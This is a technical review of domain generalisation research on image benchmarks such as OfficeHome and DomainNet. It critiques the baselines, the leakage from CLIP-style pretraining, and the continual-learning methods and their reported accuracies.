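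That paper introduces GENIE, an optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. GENIE builds on the *one-step generalisation ratio*,

R = expected fall in test loss / expected fall in training loss

after a single training step. A gradient that mostly reflects the particular training images lowers the training loss more than the test loss, which makes R small. GENIE tries to balance the contributions of all the weights to R by multiplying the gradient of weight *j* by

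(rⱼ + 1/n) / E[gⱼ²]

Here gⱼ is the gradient, E[gⱼ²] its average square, rⱼ its signal-to-noise ratio and *n* the number of training examples. GENIE therefore takes smaller steps for weights with large but noisy gradients. It also adds random noise and skips some updates at random. One weakness of the argument is that the "test" data in R come from the same distribution as the training data, so a high R doesn't by itself imply good accuracy on an unseen domain.

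The optimiser GENIE scores 69.7% on OfficeHome and 44.1% on DomainNet. ERM with Adam, the usual optimiser, scores 67.6% and 43.0% in the same comparison, which takes its baselines from an earlier paper. GENIE therefore leads by 2.1 and 1.1 points, but it would lead by 3.2 points on both datasets against DomainBed's 2021 ERM. FAD, another optimiser in the comparison, scores 69.2% and 44.4%, which is 0.5 points below GENIE on OfficeHome and 0.3 points above it on DomainNet. The GENIE paper also reports a 5.69% improvement over Adam. This is the relative increase in average accuracy over five datasets, which rises from 63.3% to 66.9%, or 3.6 points, with the largest gain on TerraIncognita.

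A second experiment in the same paper varies the training length and gives very different scores for the baselines. On OfficeHome after 5,000 steps, Adam scores 63.6%, compared with 67.6% in the main comparison, and SGD, a simpler optimiser, scores 51.3%, compared with 68.5%. SAM, which looks for flat minima, scores 69.4%, up from 68.0%, and reaches 70% after 15,000 steps. GENIE's best score in this experiment is also 70%, which it reaches in fewer steps. On OfficeHome, GENIE therefore beats SAM by 1.7 points in the main comparison but only matches it in this experiment.

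*DSP-Reg*, from 2026, penalises weights that matter much more in some source domains than in others. For each weight *k* and domain *d*, it computes the average squared gradient s_k(d). It then divides the standard deviation of these values across domains by their mean to get a coefficient c_k, and adds the penalty

λ Σ c_k g_k²

to the training loss, where g_k is the current gradient and λ sets the strength. The method scores 69.4 ± 0.3% on OfficeHome and 45.6 ± 0.2% on DomainNet over three seeds.

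*DSP-Reg* apparently copied its ERM baseline from DomainBed, since the averages match those published in 2021. It gains 2.9 and 4.7 points over that baseline on the two datasets, well beyond the noise, but its margins over recent methods are much smaller. On DomainNet it is 0.4 points ahead of the next best method, GGA, only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. On OfficeHome, SAM and two other methods score higher. The comparison leaves out SWAD, whose 2021 scores are higher than *DSP-Reg*'s on both datasets and also higher than GENIE's.

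*DSP-Reg* includes an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. The test, run on PACS, sets λ to zero, which turns the method into ERM and could have provided a retuned baseline. But the four accuracies, 97.2, 84.7, 80.8 and 79.3, are identical to DomainBed's published ERM scores. New training runs would almost never match all four to the decimal, so these numbers also look copied. If so, the two-point gain in the ablation could partly reflect differences between the two set-ups.

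Nguyen and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison. Their method, MESSI, uses a *mixture of experts*, a set of small networks with a router that sets how much each one contributes for a given image. Each expert aligns features only between the domains it mainly handles, rather than across all source domains. With DeiT-S, a small transformer, MESSI scores 76.1 ± 0.2% on OfficeHome and 48.6 ± 0.3% on DomainNet, compared with 72.2 ± 0.4% and 47.3 ± 0.2% for ERM with the same transformer.

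These gains of 3.9 and 1.3 points exceed the variation over three seeds, but switching ERM from a ResNet-50 to DeiT-S adds more in the same experiments, 5.6 and 5.7 points. The DomainNet gain also depends on how MESSI measures the distance between features. With a measure that needs less computation, it scores 46.2%, below ERM. The version that needs more computation takes about six times as long to train as GMoE, an earlier mixture of experts on the same transformer, and is only 0.8 points more accurate on DomainNet.

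Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each part of their method contributes to its accuracy on PACS. Plain ERM scored 86.2%, a mixture of experts without alignment scored 89.1%, and the full method scored 90.9%, so more than half of the improvement came from the architecture. They don't report the same breakdown for OfficeHome or DomainNet.

Their ResNet-50 results also cast doubt on CORAL, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had recommended alongside ERM. CORAL scores 66.0% on OfficeHome and 39.2% on DomainNet, below ERM on both, though it beat ERM on both in DomainBed. Less thorough tuning may explain the difference, but CORAL also did not beat ERM in the transformer experiments of Yu and colleagues.

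### A multimodal benchmark from 2026

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar study on models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets, covering action recognition, fault diagnosis in motors and sentiment analysis. They tried each method with its default settings and ten randomly drawn configurations, selected the best configuration using the source domains, and retrained it with two more seeds. In total, they trained 7,402 networks.

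They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM and that none is consistently best. The second conclusion has strong support. For example, MBCD has the highest average on one action-recognition dataset with video and sound (64.9%, against 59.8% for ERM) but falls below ERM on fault diagnosis and sentiment analysis.

Calling the gains over ERM "marginal" is harder to defend. On fault diagnosis, the method MOOSA averages 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. The tests with several source domains produce ten averages (four input combinations on each of two action-recognition datasets, plus fault diagnosis and sentiment analysis), and MOOSA, CMRF and JAT each have higher accuracy than ERM on all ten. Some of the smaller gains could be noise, since the best lead on sentiment analysis is only one point and the tables have no error bars. Even so, the consistent lead of these three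 methods over ERM differs from DomainBed's result.

Part of the difference may come from components of the methods that could improve accuracy even without a change of domain. MOOSA, for example, also trains the network to predict one kind of input from another and balances their influence. On fault diagnosis, MOOSA is still more than 20 points below networks trained on the test domain itself, which reach 99.9%.

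## Experiments that change the pretraining

Most comparisons of training methods start every method from the same pretrained network. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much of the score comes from pretraining. If the pretraining data included thousands of sketches, sketches are not new to the network, even when DomainNet's sketches are withheld during fine-tuning. Several groups have therefore varied the pretraining, or sorted the test images by how well pretraining prepared the network for them.

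### Linear probing against full fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues compared linear probing, which trains only the last layer, with full fine-tuning. They used ERM for both, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's photographs and labels. Full fine-tuning can learn much more from the source domains, so it should do better if accuracy on the unseen domain depends mainly on them. On OfficeHome it did worse on three domains out of four:

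| Unseen domain | Linear probing (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | Distance from ImageNet (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 64.0 | 61.1 | 62.2 |
| Clipart | 50.3 | 51.1 | 92.3 |
| Product | 77.7 | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Real-World | 79.7 | 75.7 | 57.0 |
| Mean | 67.9 | 65.5 | |

The last column is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features a standard network computes for two sets of images. A lower value means the sets look more alike.

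Since linear probing relies more on the pretrained features, Yu and colleagues infer that most of the accuracy in such cases comes from pretraining. They call this leakage of test information, which is separate from the leakage in oracle selection. ImageNet contains photographs of similar objects with similar labels, so a domain of photographs is not really unseen.

The distances fit this inference fairly well. Clipart is the furthest from ImageNet and the only domain where fine-tuning scores higher. On PACS, the two methods are nearly level on photographs (97.7% for probing and 97.4% for fine-tuning), but on sketches, which are much further from ImageNet, probing scores 45.9% and fine-tuning 77.1%. An exception is Product, which is further from ImageNet than Art, yet probing has a slightly larger advantage on Product.

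On DomainNet, by contrast, fine-tuning is more accurate overall, at 41.5% against 32.6% for probing. Probing is ahead only on photographs, by 61.9% to 59.0%, and fine-tuning leads by nearly 19 points on sketches. The source domains therefore contribute a good deal here, perhaps because DomainNet has far more images to learn from and most of its styles look little like ImageNet.

Yu and colleagues then changed the pretraining. *Self-supervised* methods such as MoCo and SimCLR learn from images without labels, for example by training a network to recognise that two altered copies come from the same picture. The table shows mean accuracy on OfficeHome.

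| Network | Pretraining | Linear probing (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | with labels | 62.3 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-50 | with labels | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | with labels | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2, no labels | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR-v2, no labels | 7.5 | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo-v3, no labels | 61.0 | 68.0 |

Probing wins with all three networks pretrained with labels and loses with all those pretrained without them. Yu and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining leaks less. However, the self-supervised networks still saw photographs during pretraining, only without labels, so the Real-World style is hardly new to them.

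The reversal could also have a simpler explanation, that a single linear layer can't make good use of self-supervised features. SimCLR-v2 is an extreme case, with 7.5% accuracy for probing and 53.8% for fine-tuning. Probing accuracy this low is a poor measure of what the network has learned, so fine-tuning accuracy is a better guide to what the pretraining labels contribute. Without those labels, it falls by 8.2 points with the ResNet-50 and 5.5 points with the transformer.

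A rival explanation for why fine-tuning loses when the network had labels in pretraining comes from a theoretical analysis by Kumar and colleagues (2021), cited by Yu and colleagues. It shows that fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features. A new last layer starts with random weights, so its first errors are large and cause changes throughout the network. The features change for images like those in the source domains, but less for other images. The last layer adapts to the changed features, so it no longer matches the features of images from an unseen domain.

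Leakage and distortion are compatible explanations, since both require pretrained features that already work on the test domain. If the problem is leakage, the benchmark needs a different starting network, whereas if it is distortion, the training method needs to damage the pretrained features less. In the second case, the features may be good because they are general, not because ImageNet contains the test domain. Comparing probing with fine-tuning can't distinguish between these possibilities.

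Changing the pretraining also changed the ranking of methods. RSC rose from seventh out of ten to second with both self-supervised networks, while Fishr fell from third to eighth with one and sixth with the other. Yu and colleagues also ranked the methods using networks trained without any pretraining. The rank correlation with these results was 0.26 for the ordinary pretrained ResNet-50, 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3. None of these correlations is significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.65 with only ten methods. The new rankings also used different tuning and, for some datasets, two test domains at a time. The results are therefore suggestive evidence that some methods owe their rank to the starting network.

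### Pretraining on images of one style

CLIP raises the same problem in a stronger form, because its training images come from the whole web. They can include copies of test images or different images in the same style. An earlier study removed close matches to several test sets from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well on those test sets, but removing copies of particular sketches leaves millions of other sketches in the training data.

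Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the style itself. They started from LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned web images, and filtered it as follows:

1. Remove near-duplicates, which leaves about 200 million images.
2. Label 19,000 of them by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The criterion is texture. Photographs and realistic computer graphics with fine texture count as natural, while sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture count as renditions.
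3. Train classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images, and use the rest for validation and testing.
4. Set a strict threshold for each class, so that 98% of the validation images accepted as natural really are natural, and likewise for renditions.
5. Apply the classifiers to all 200 million images.

This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The strict thresholds excluded 64% of the images as ambiguous. At least 8% of the 200 million images appear to be renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. Sketches are therefore much closer to an unseen domain for a network pretrained on ImageNet than for CLIP.

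Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models with the small ViT-B/32 transformer from scratch on several sets of 57 million images and tested them without fine-tuning. In the table, the photographic average covers DomainNet's real domain and four other sets of photographs. The rendition average covers DomainNet's other five domains and two sets of ImageNet objects in other styles. The last column uses only test images that the style classifier labelled as renditions with high confidence.

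| Training images | Photographic tests (%) | Rendition tests (%) | Rendition tests, filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the 200 million | 37.6 | 40.7 | 39.6 |

Training on natural images alone makes almost no difference to accuracy on photographs but cuts accuracy on renditions by about half. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions restores the lost accuracy. The researchers repeated the comparison with a random sample at dataset sizes from 4 to 57 million images. On most of the filtered rendition sets, including DomainNet's, the model trained on natural images reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of the model trained on the random sample, and this ratio hardly changed with dataset size. More photographs therefore don't seem to close the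 gap, at least up to 57 million.

This is strong evidence that CLIP's accuracy on sketches and clip art depends heavily on having seen such styles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues go further in their abstract, calling generalisation from web-scale data an illusion. Their results are less stark, since 17.8% is far above chance. They also found that models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what a model learns from photographs carries over.

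Filtering by style also changes which objects appear, and the researchers did not control for this. DomainNet has a dragon class, for example, and a set of natural images probably contains few dragons. Part of the drop on renditions could come from missing objects rather than missing styles, although the stable accuracy on photographs suggests this is not the main cause.

LAION-Natural also differs from a domain generalisation benchmark because it offers only one broad style to learn from. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on several styles. They combined captioned photographs with DomainNet images, which they captioned using templates, and kept the total amount of training data similar across experiments. They then tested the models on sketches of a chosen group of classes.

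| Training images | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 |
| Photographs and other DomainNet styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

The second row is domain generalisation in the strict sense, because sketches are missing from pretraining too (apart from any stray ones among the photographs). Training on other styles raises accuracy by 10.6 points, which closes about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last. On clip art, the corresponding scores were 27.4% without any clip art in training and 36.6% with clip art of the tested classes. Models failed to generalise to quickdraw even when trained on all the other styles, which Kempf and colleagues attribute to doodles sharing too few internal features with the other domains.

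Surprisingly, adding sketches of other classes lowered accuracy, probably because the model learned to associate sketches with only those classes. A similar shortcut can arise in a task sequence when each style appears with only some of the classes. Adding sketches of objects outside DomainNet's classes instead raised accuracy to 36.9%. Saying that the pretraining data contain sketches is therefore not enough to describe leakage, because it also matters which objects the sketches show.

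### Well-aligned and poorly aligned images

A model can also learn some images in a familiar style better than others. The experiments in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* measure this image by image with an *alignment score*. For an image I and the text T, which is "A photo of a" followed by the correct class name, it is the cosine similarity

score(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

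where f(I) and g(T) are CLIP's vectors for the image and the text before any fine-tuning. A high score means that pretraining has already placed the picture near its correct name. The network was a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP pretrained on LAION-400M.

The researchers dropped images with scores below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often had the class name written in the picture. They then split the rest at 0.21, where the accuracy of existing methods began to rise steeply. They acknowledge that this threshold is partly a matter of judgement, and released the scores so that others can choose a different one.

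They also tried a more obvious measure of leakage, the similarity between each test image and its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M. Some test images had exact copies there, but this similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. When they split OfficeHome by it, accuracy was 86.8% on the more similar images and 78.3% on the less similar ones, a far smaller gap than the alignment score gives.

Every method trained on the full source domains, and only the test images were split. The table includes CLIPood, which fine-tunes CLIP while keeping its weights and outputs close to those of the original model. *Zero-shot* CLIP classifies from the class names alone, without fine-tuning. The last row shows a model trained on 80% of the images from every domain, including the test domain, and tested on the other 20%. All figures are percentages.

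| Model | DomainNet, well aligned | DomainNet, poorly aligned | DomainNet, full | OfficeHome, well aligned | OfficeHome, poorly aligned | OfficeHome, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 74.9 | 26.3 | 59.5 | 88.9 | 48.1 | 85.4 |
| ERM | 63.1 | 22.3 | 50.5 | 78.1 | 42.9 | 75.0 |
| SWAD | 72.3 | 28.6 | 57.9 | 84.8 | 49.9 | 81.8 |
| CLIPood | 78.9 | 33.9 | 63.6 | 90.9 | 63.9 | 88.3 |
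| Trained on the test domain too | 81.6 | 48.8 | 70.4 | 88.5 | 61.9 | 86.2 |

Zero-shot CLIP beat CLIP fine-tuned with ERM by 9.0 points on DomainNet and 10.4 on OfficeHome. Training on hundreds of thousands of labelled source images made the model worse at the unseen domain. Accuracy fell most on Infographics, from 49.6% to 27.4%. Quickdraw was the only domain in either dataset where ERM did better (19.0% against 12.7%), probably because CLIP was so poor at recognising doodles to begin with that fine-tuning had less to damage.

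This looks like the distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. Their remedy is to train the last layer first and then the whole network, so that the last layer's random initial weights can't distort the features. Here it scored 51.3% on DomainNet and 75.5% on OfficeHome, less than a point above ERM. CLIPood gains about 13 points over ERM on both datasets by staying close to the original network throughout training. The random last layer is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the damage in this experiment.

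Every model does far worse on poorly aligned images. CLIPood's accuracy drops by 45 points on DomainNet and 27 on OfficeHome. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* takes this as evidence that current methods rely on what CLIP learned in pretraining and learn few new features that generalise.

### Hard images and wrong labels

One objection is that a low alignment score may simply mark a difficult image, which a model would fail on whatever its pretraining. The object may be tiny, the picture may contain several other things, or the label may be wrong, as the researchers found for about one image in nine at the lower end of the poorly aligned group.

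The model trained on the test domain provides a rough check, because it has already seen that domain. Its accuracy on DomainNet still falls by 32.8 points, from 81.6% to 48.8%, while CLIPood's falls by 45. Nearly three-quarters of CLIPood's drop therefore occurs even when the domain is familiar. On OfficeHome the two drops are almost identical, at 26.6 and 27.0 points, and CLIPood is slightly more accurate on both groups of images. The drop on OfficeHome is therefore not evidence of a failure to generalise across domains.

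DomainNet still provides some evidence that training images from the test domain help more where CLIP's pretraining helped less. On well-aligned images, CLIPood is only 2.7 points behind the model trained on the test domain, but on poorly aligned images the gap is 14.9 points.

Other results suggest that many poorly aligned images are inherently hard to classify. The researchers used an object detector to measure the size of the labelled object in each image, and images with smaller objects tended to have lower alignment scores. They also ran one of the better methods on DINOv2, a network pretrained without captions. On OfficeHome, it scored 87.4% on the well-aligned images and 58.9% on the poorly aligned ones. This gap was almost the same as with CLIP, even though the images had been split using CLIP's scores. The researchers attribute this to both networks having learned from similar web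 images, but inherently difficult images would produce the same pattern.

The check is imperfect because the model trained on the test domain also started from CLIP. If pretraining gave it poor features for certain images, the extra training may not have fixed them. Its accuracy is also not an upper bound, since CLIPood beats it on OfficeHome.

The claim that these methods mainly exploit pretraining is also too strong for CLIPood. Compared with zero-shot CLIP, it gains 4.0 points on well-aligned images and 7.6 on poorly aligned ones in DomainNet, and 2.0 and 15.8 points in OfficeHome. So fine-tuning helped more on the images that pretraining had aligned poorly. Some of this difference is expected, because zero-shot CLIP has more room to improve on images chosen for their low scores. Individual predictions on PACS show the same tendency. On well-aligned images, CLIPood corrected 70 of zero-shot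 CLIP's mistakes and introduced 179 new ones, while on poorly aligned images it corrected 62 and introduced 15.

### CLIP-based methods and the top scores of 2026

By 2026, the highest scores on both datasets came from CLIP. Gan and Wei (2026), in *SHED*, report averages of 87.7% on OfficeHome and 63.9% on DomainNet, about 17 points above SWAD's published scores with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. Most methods of this kind keep the text vectors of the class names in place of a new last layer. For an image *x* with vector f(x), the probability of class *y* is

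exp(cos(f(x), t_y)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(f(x), t_c)/τ), summed over all classes *c*

where t_c is the text vector of class *c* and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the model favours the nearest name. Fine-tuning adjusts the image network so that the correct class gets a higher probability.

SHED is based on the idea that an image's vector reflects its style as well as its class, while a class name says little about style. For each source domain *s*, it computes the average image vector μ_s, subtracts it from every image in that domain, and rescales the result to length one:

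(f(x) − μ_s) / ‖f(x) − μ_s‖

It also subtracts the average text vector from each class name's vector. A penalty keeps the image vectors close to those of the original CLIP. The average image vector for an unseen domain isn't available at test time, so Gan and Wei write prompts for extra styles, use them to estimate the image averages, and weight the predictions by how well each style fits the image. If the extra styles include the test domain, Gan and Wei have in effect given the model the domain's name, though none of its images. This can't matter much, since leaving out the extra styles lowers the DomainNet score by only 0.3 points.

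| Model | Trained on source domains | OfficeHome (%) | DomainNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHED | yes | 87.7 | 63.9 |
| CLIPCEIL | yes | 87.7 | 63.6 |
| CLIPood | yes | 87.0 | 63.5 |
| ERM | yes | 83.3 | 59.9 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | no | 82.0 | 57.5 |
| Zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14, one prompt | no | 86.5 | – |
| Zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14, eight views | no | 88.8 | – |

The first five rows come from Gan and Wei. The last two come from *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), which uses ViT-L/14, one of the larger CLIP networks. The first five rows probably use a smaller one, such as ViT-B/16, judging by the zero-shot score. All the models start from CLIP's pretraining on hundreds of millions of captioned web images.

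The larger network scores 86.5% on OfficeHome without any source images, more than ERM and nearly as much as the best fine-tuned models. Averaging its predictions over several prompts and eight altered versions of each image raises this to 88.8%, above SHED. A user who only wants high accuracy on OfficeHome might therefore do better with a larger pretrained network than by fine-tuning a smaller one, though the larger network takes more computation to run.

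The leading methods score similarly. SHED ties with CLIPCEIL on OfficeHome and leads it by 0.3 points on DomainNet. Replacing style subtraction, SHED's central idea, with ordinary alignment lowers its DomainNet score from 63.9% to 63.0%, a drop equal to about a quarter of its four-point lead over ERM. Accuracy on quickdraw remains low, with SHED scoring 21.3% there and averaging 72.4% on the other five domains. SWAD, starting from the LAION version of CLIP, reached 25.2% on quickdraw, though its overall average was much lower.

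Gan and Wei also find that fine-tuned ERM beats zero-shot CLIP, so fine-tuning does not have to make CLIP worse. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* reports the opposite result. Gan and Wei's ERM scores 8.3 points higher than that paper's on OfficeHome and 9.4 points higher on DomainNet, although their zero-shot scores are lower. One likely reason is that their ERM keeps the class names' text vectors, while the other paper's apparently trains a new last layer, as DomainBed does. "ERM with CLIP" can therefore refer to two different baselines, and a new method looks much better when compared with the weaker one.

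*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains an image network to match CLIP's text vectors and ignores CLIP's image features, which most CLIP-based methods assume it helps to preserve. On PACS, Lyou, Choi and colleagues found that the features of image networks, including CLIP's, retained a lot of information about an image's domain, while those of text networks given detailed captions of the same images retained almost none. They report state-of-the-art results with several networks. The method still depends on web-scale pretraining, because the text vectors come from CLIP.

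Other researchers use no source images. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns about styles through text prompts. Simply adding the words "a random style of" to the prompt helped slightly with a CLIP ResNet-50 but generally lowered accuracy with the larger ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The paper's comparison marks which methods use source data. This is now necessary because two scores on the same unseen domain may come from models that differ in whether they used any source domains.

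### Whether to remove pretraining

Yu and colleagues recommend comparing domain generalisation methods on networks with self-supervised pretraining or no pretraining. Otherwise, they argue, a method can rank higher by making better use of the pretrained weights without learning anything more general from the source domains. For example, in their results on OfficeHome, linear probing beats full fine-tuning by 2.4 points, more than CORAL's lead over ERM in DomainBed, although linear probing does nothing to improve generalisation between domains.

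OfficeHome is too small to train a large network well from scratch, and a ranking of methods at 17% accuracy may not hold for the networks people use. The 7.6% that a ResNet-50 reached on DomainNet without pretraining may also understate what a network can learn from the source domains. When Yu and colleagues trained from scratch, they raised the learning rate and used 60,000 steps, four times their usual number on DomainNet. Self-supervised pretraining avoids these problems but still exposes the network to photographs.

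The opposite position is to accept pretraining because deployed models have it. If CLIP recognises sketches because it has seen millions of them, someone who needs a sketch classifier has no reason to object. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* treats CLIP pretraining as the more realistic setting and proposes reporting well-aligned and poorly aligned images separately. It argues for continued work on fine-tuning because some specialised kinds of image will always be missing from web data. Yu and colleagues partly agree, writing that anyone who wants the highest test accuracy should use the strongest pretrained weights available.

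Pretraining on data filtered by style, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, keeps much of the scale of modern pretraining while making the test style nearly absent. But their 28 or so CLIP models took about 8,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, and holding out infographics instead of renditions would require a new style classifier and new models.

The disagreement is mostly about what the score should measure. An accuracy of 88% on OfficeHome is good evidence that a CLIP model recognises household objects in these four styles, but weak evidence that training on three styles teaches a model to handle a fourth. The gain over the same network's zero-shot score is more informative about the effect of training. In Gan and Wei's experiments, this gain was 5.7 points on OfficeHome and 6.4 on DomainNet.

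Even this gain can have other causes. The marker and toy classes make up much of OfficeHome's poorly aligned group, and both names are vague. A model can learn from the source images which objects are labelled "toys", and that would raise its accuracy on an unseen domain even if it learned nothing about changes of style.

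## Experiments that train on domains in sequence

A pretrained network has useful features for many visual styles, but it can lose them when it learns DomainNet's domains one at a time. In a comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, plain fine-tuning on the six domains in turn gave a final average accuracy of 39.5% and forgetting (the average drop from a domain's best accuracy to its final one) of 28.8 points. EWC, an older method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier domains, did only slightly better, with 41.6% accuracy and 26.8 points of forgetting.

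Newer methods usually freeze most of a pretrained transformer and train small additions to it. They differ mainly in what they keep from earlier domains, which can be images, prompts or adapters, merged weights, or statistics of the network's features.

### What the methods keep from earlier domains

*Replay* means storing some images from each domain and mixing them into later training. One replay method, iCaRL, also penalises the network when its outputs drift from those of the previous stage's model. Replay counters forgetting directly, but it cannot be used where privacy rules forbid storing images.

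A *prompt* is a short series of learned vectors that enters a frozen transformer along with the image. L2P has one pool of prompts for all domains and picks the best-matching ones for each image, so training on a later domain can improve or spoil prompts that earlier domains use. S-Prompts trains a separate prompt for each domain and then freezes it, so later training can neither spoil nor improve it. At test time, S-Prompts predicts an image's domain by comparing the image's features with stored cluster centres, and uses that domain's prompt.

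*Adapters*, small sets of extra weights inside the network, can also be shared across domains or kept separate. MIRA, by Agrawal and colleagues, stores separate adapters for each domain and learns how to combine them for each image.

*Weight merging*, which DUCT uses, fine-tunes the network on each new domain and combines the new weights with the earlier ones. This can take a lot of storage. Kong and colleagues found that DUCT needed about 355 times as much on DomainNet as their own method, which needed 14 megabytes.

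The last group of methods stores *feature statistics*. SimpleCIL, for example, freezes the whole network, stores the average feature vector of each class, and assigns an image to the class whose average is most similar to the image's own features. RanPAC randomly projects the features into a space with many more dimensions and fits a linear classifier there.

Statistics can also replace stored images as training data. Li and colleagues do this in DCE (Dual-Balance Collaborative Experts), which they designed for data where some classes have far more images than others. It works as follows:

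1. On the first domain, train a prompt, then freeze it along with the rest of the network.
2. On every domain, train three small classifiers, called experts, on the network's features.
3. Store the mean feature vector of each class in that domain, and one covariance matrix for the whole domain.
4. Draw artificial feature vectors from normal distributions with these means and covariances, equally many for every class in every domain so far.
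5. Use them to train a selector that decides how much weight each expert gets for a given image.

The three experts share one loss, with *k* set to 0, 1 and 2:

−log [ exp(v_y + k log p_y) / Σ exp(v_c + k log p_c) ], summed over all classes *c*

Here v_c is the expert's score for class *c*, p_c is that class's share of the domain's training images, and *y* is the correct class. With *k* = 0 this is the ordinary loss, which leads the expert to favour common classes. With *k* = 1 the added term gives common classes their advantage during training, so the expert doesn't have to learn it. The term is removed at test time, which makes the expert's predictions more balanced. With *k* = 2 the added term is twice as large, and the expert favours rare classes.

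### Accuracy over five domain orders

Li and colleagues trained every method on five orders of the domains, starting from the same ViT-B/16 transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The replay methods, iCaRL and MEMO, stored ten images per class. The table shows final accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five orders. Common classes have more than 100 training images in a domain, and rare classes fewer than 20.

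| Method | Keeps | OfficeHome | DomainNet | DomainNet, common classes | DomainNet, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCIL | class averages | 76.2 ± 0.0 | 40.6 ± 0.0 | 41.5 | 30.8 |
| L2P | shared prompts | 80.5 ± 0.6 | 45.2 ± 2.3 | 46.7 | 37.3 |
| S-iPrompt (a version of S-Prompts) | a prompt per domain | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 57.9 ± 0.2 | 61.3 | 31.5 |
| iCaRL | images | 83.5 ± 0.7 | 55.9 ± 1.7 | 58.0 | 36.5 |
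| MEMO | images, extra network blocks | 79.1 ± 1.2 | 56.4 ± 1.4 | 58.3 | 38.2 |
| RanPAC | feature statistics | 83.3 ± 0.3 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 58.3 | 40.0 |
| DCE | feature statistics, experts | 84.4 ± 0.2 | 63.5 ± 0.5 | 65.2 | 50.8 |

DCE leads by 5.6 points on DomainNet but by only 0.9 on OfficeHome. The OfficeHome test set has ten images per class, apparently in each domain, which would make 2,600 images. A single accuracy measured on that many images has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, although part of the error cancels when two methods are tested on the same images. The OfficeHome lead is therefore weak evidence that DCE is more accurate.

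The two prompt methods show the cost of each design. S-iPrompt, with separate prompts, is 14.6 points ahead of L2P on common classes but 5.8 points behind on rare ones, which have the most to gain from other domains' images. Replay has no clear advantage here, since iCaRL and RanPAC are within 0.2 points of each other on both datasets. Ten images per class is a small memory, however, and a larger one might help. (RanPAC's OfficeHome score is also uncertain. The detailed results give another method, CODA-Prompt, exactly the same scores in all five orders, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.)

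Li and colleagues measure how each class's accuracy changes between the stage where the model learned it and the end of the sequence. They use this instead of standard forgetting because rare classes often improve after the model has moved on to other domains. SimpleCIL has the best result on this measure but the lowest DomainNet accuracy in the table. It never trains the network, so later domains can do little to lower its accuracy on earlier classes.

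### Accuracy and forgetting in a single order

In their 2026 experiments, Kong and colleagues do report forgetting, but for only one order of the domains, which is alphabetical in both datasets. They split the images of each class in each domain 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, and average the results over three random seeds.

The table also gives each method's average best accuracy on DomainNet, which follows from the other two figures. For T domains, it is

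average best accuracy = final average accuracy + ((T − 1)/T) × forgetting

where the last domain's final accuracy counts as its best. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Method | OfficeHome, final | OfficeHome, forgetting | DomainNet, final | DomainNet, forgetting | DomainNet, average best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODA-Prompt (shared prompts) | 87.2 | 4.7 | 53.6 | 21.5 | 71.5 |
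| MoE (expert adapters) | 87.5 | 1.8 | 63.6 | 17.9 | 78.5 |
| DUCT (merged weights) | 87.2 | 4.3 | 66.4 | 4.1 | 69.8 |
| Kong and colleagues (feature statistics) | 87.8 | 0.2 | 61.8 | 4.0 | 65.1 |
| SOYO (separate parameters per domain) | 72.3 | 0.3 | 51.2 | 2.0 | 52.9 |
| GraphKeeper (designed for graph data) | 22.6 | 0.6 | 51.8 | 8.6 | 59.0 |
| DIDD (small synthetic datasets) | 29.5 | 3.9 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 13.4 |

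Ranking methods by forgetting alone would be badly misleading. On DomainNet, DIDD forgets less than a quarter as much as CODA-Prompt, but only because it learns so little, with an average best accuracy of 13.4%. SOYO is a milder case. It forgets the least on DomainNet, but its final accuracy is 15 points below DUCT's.

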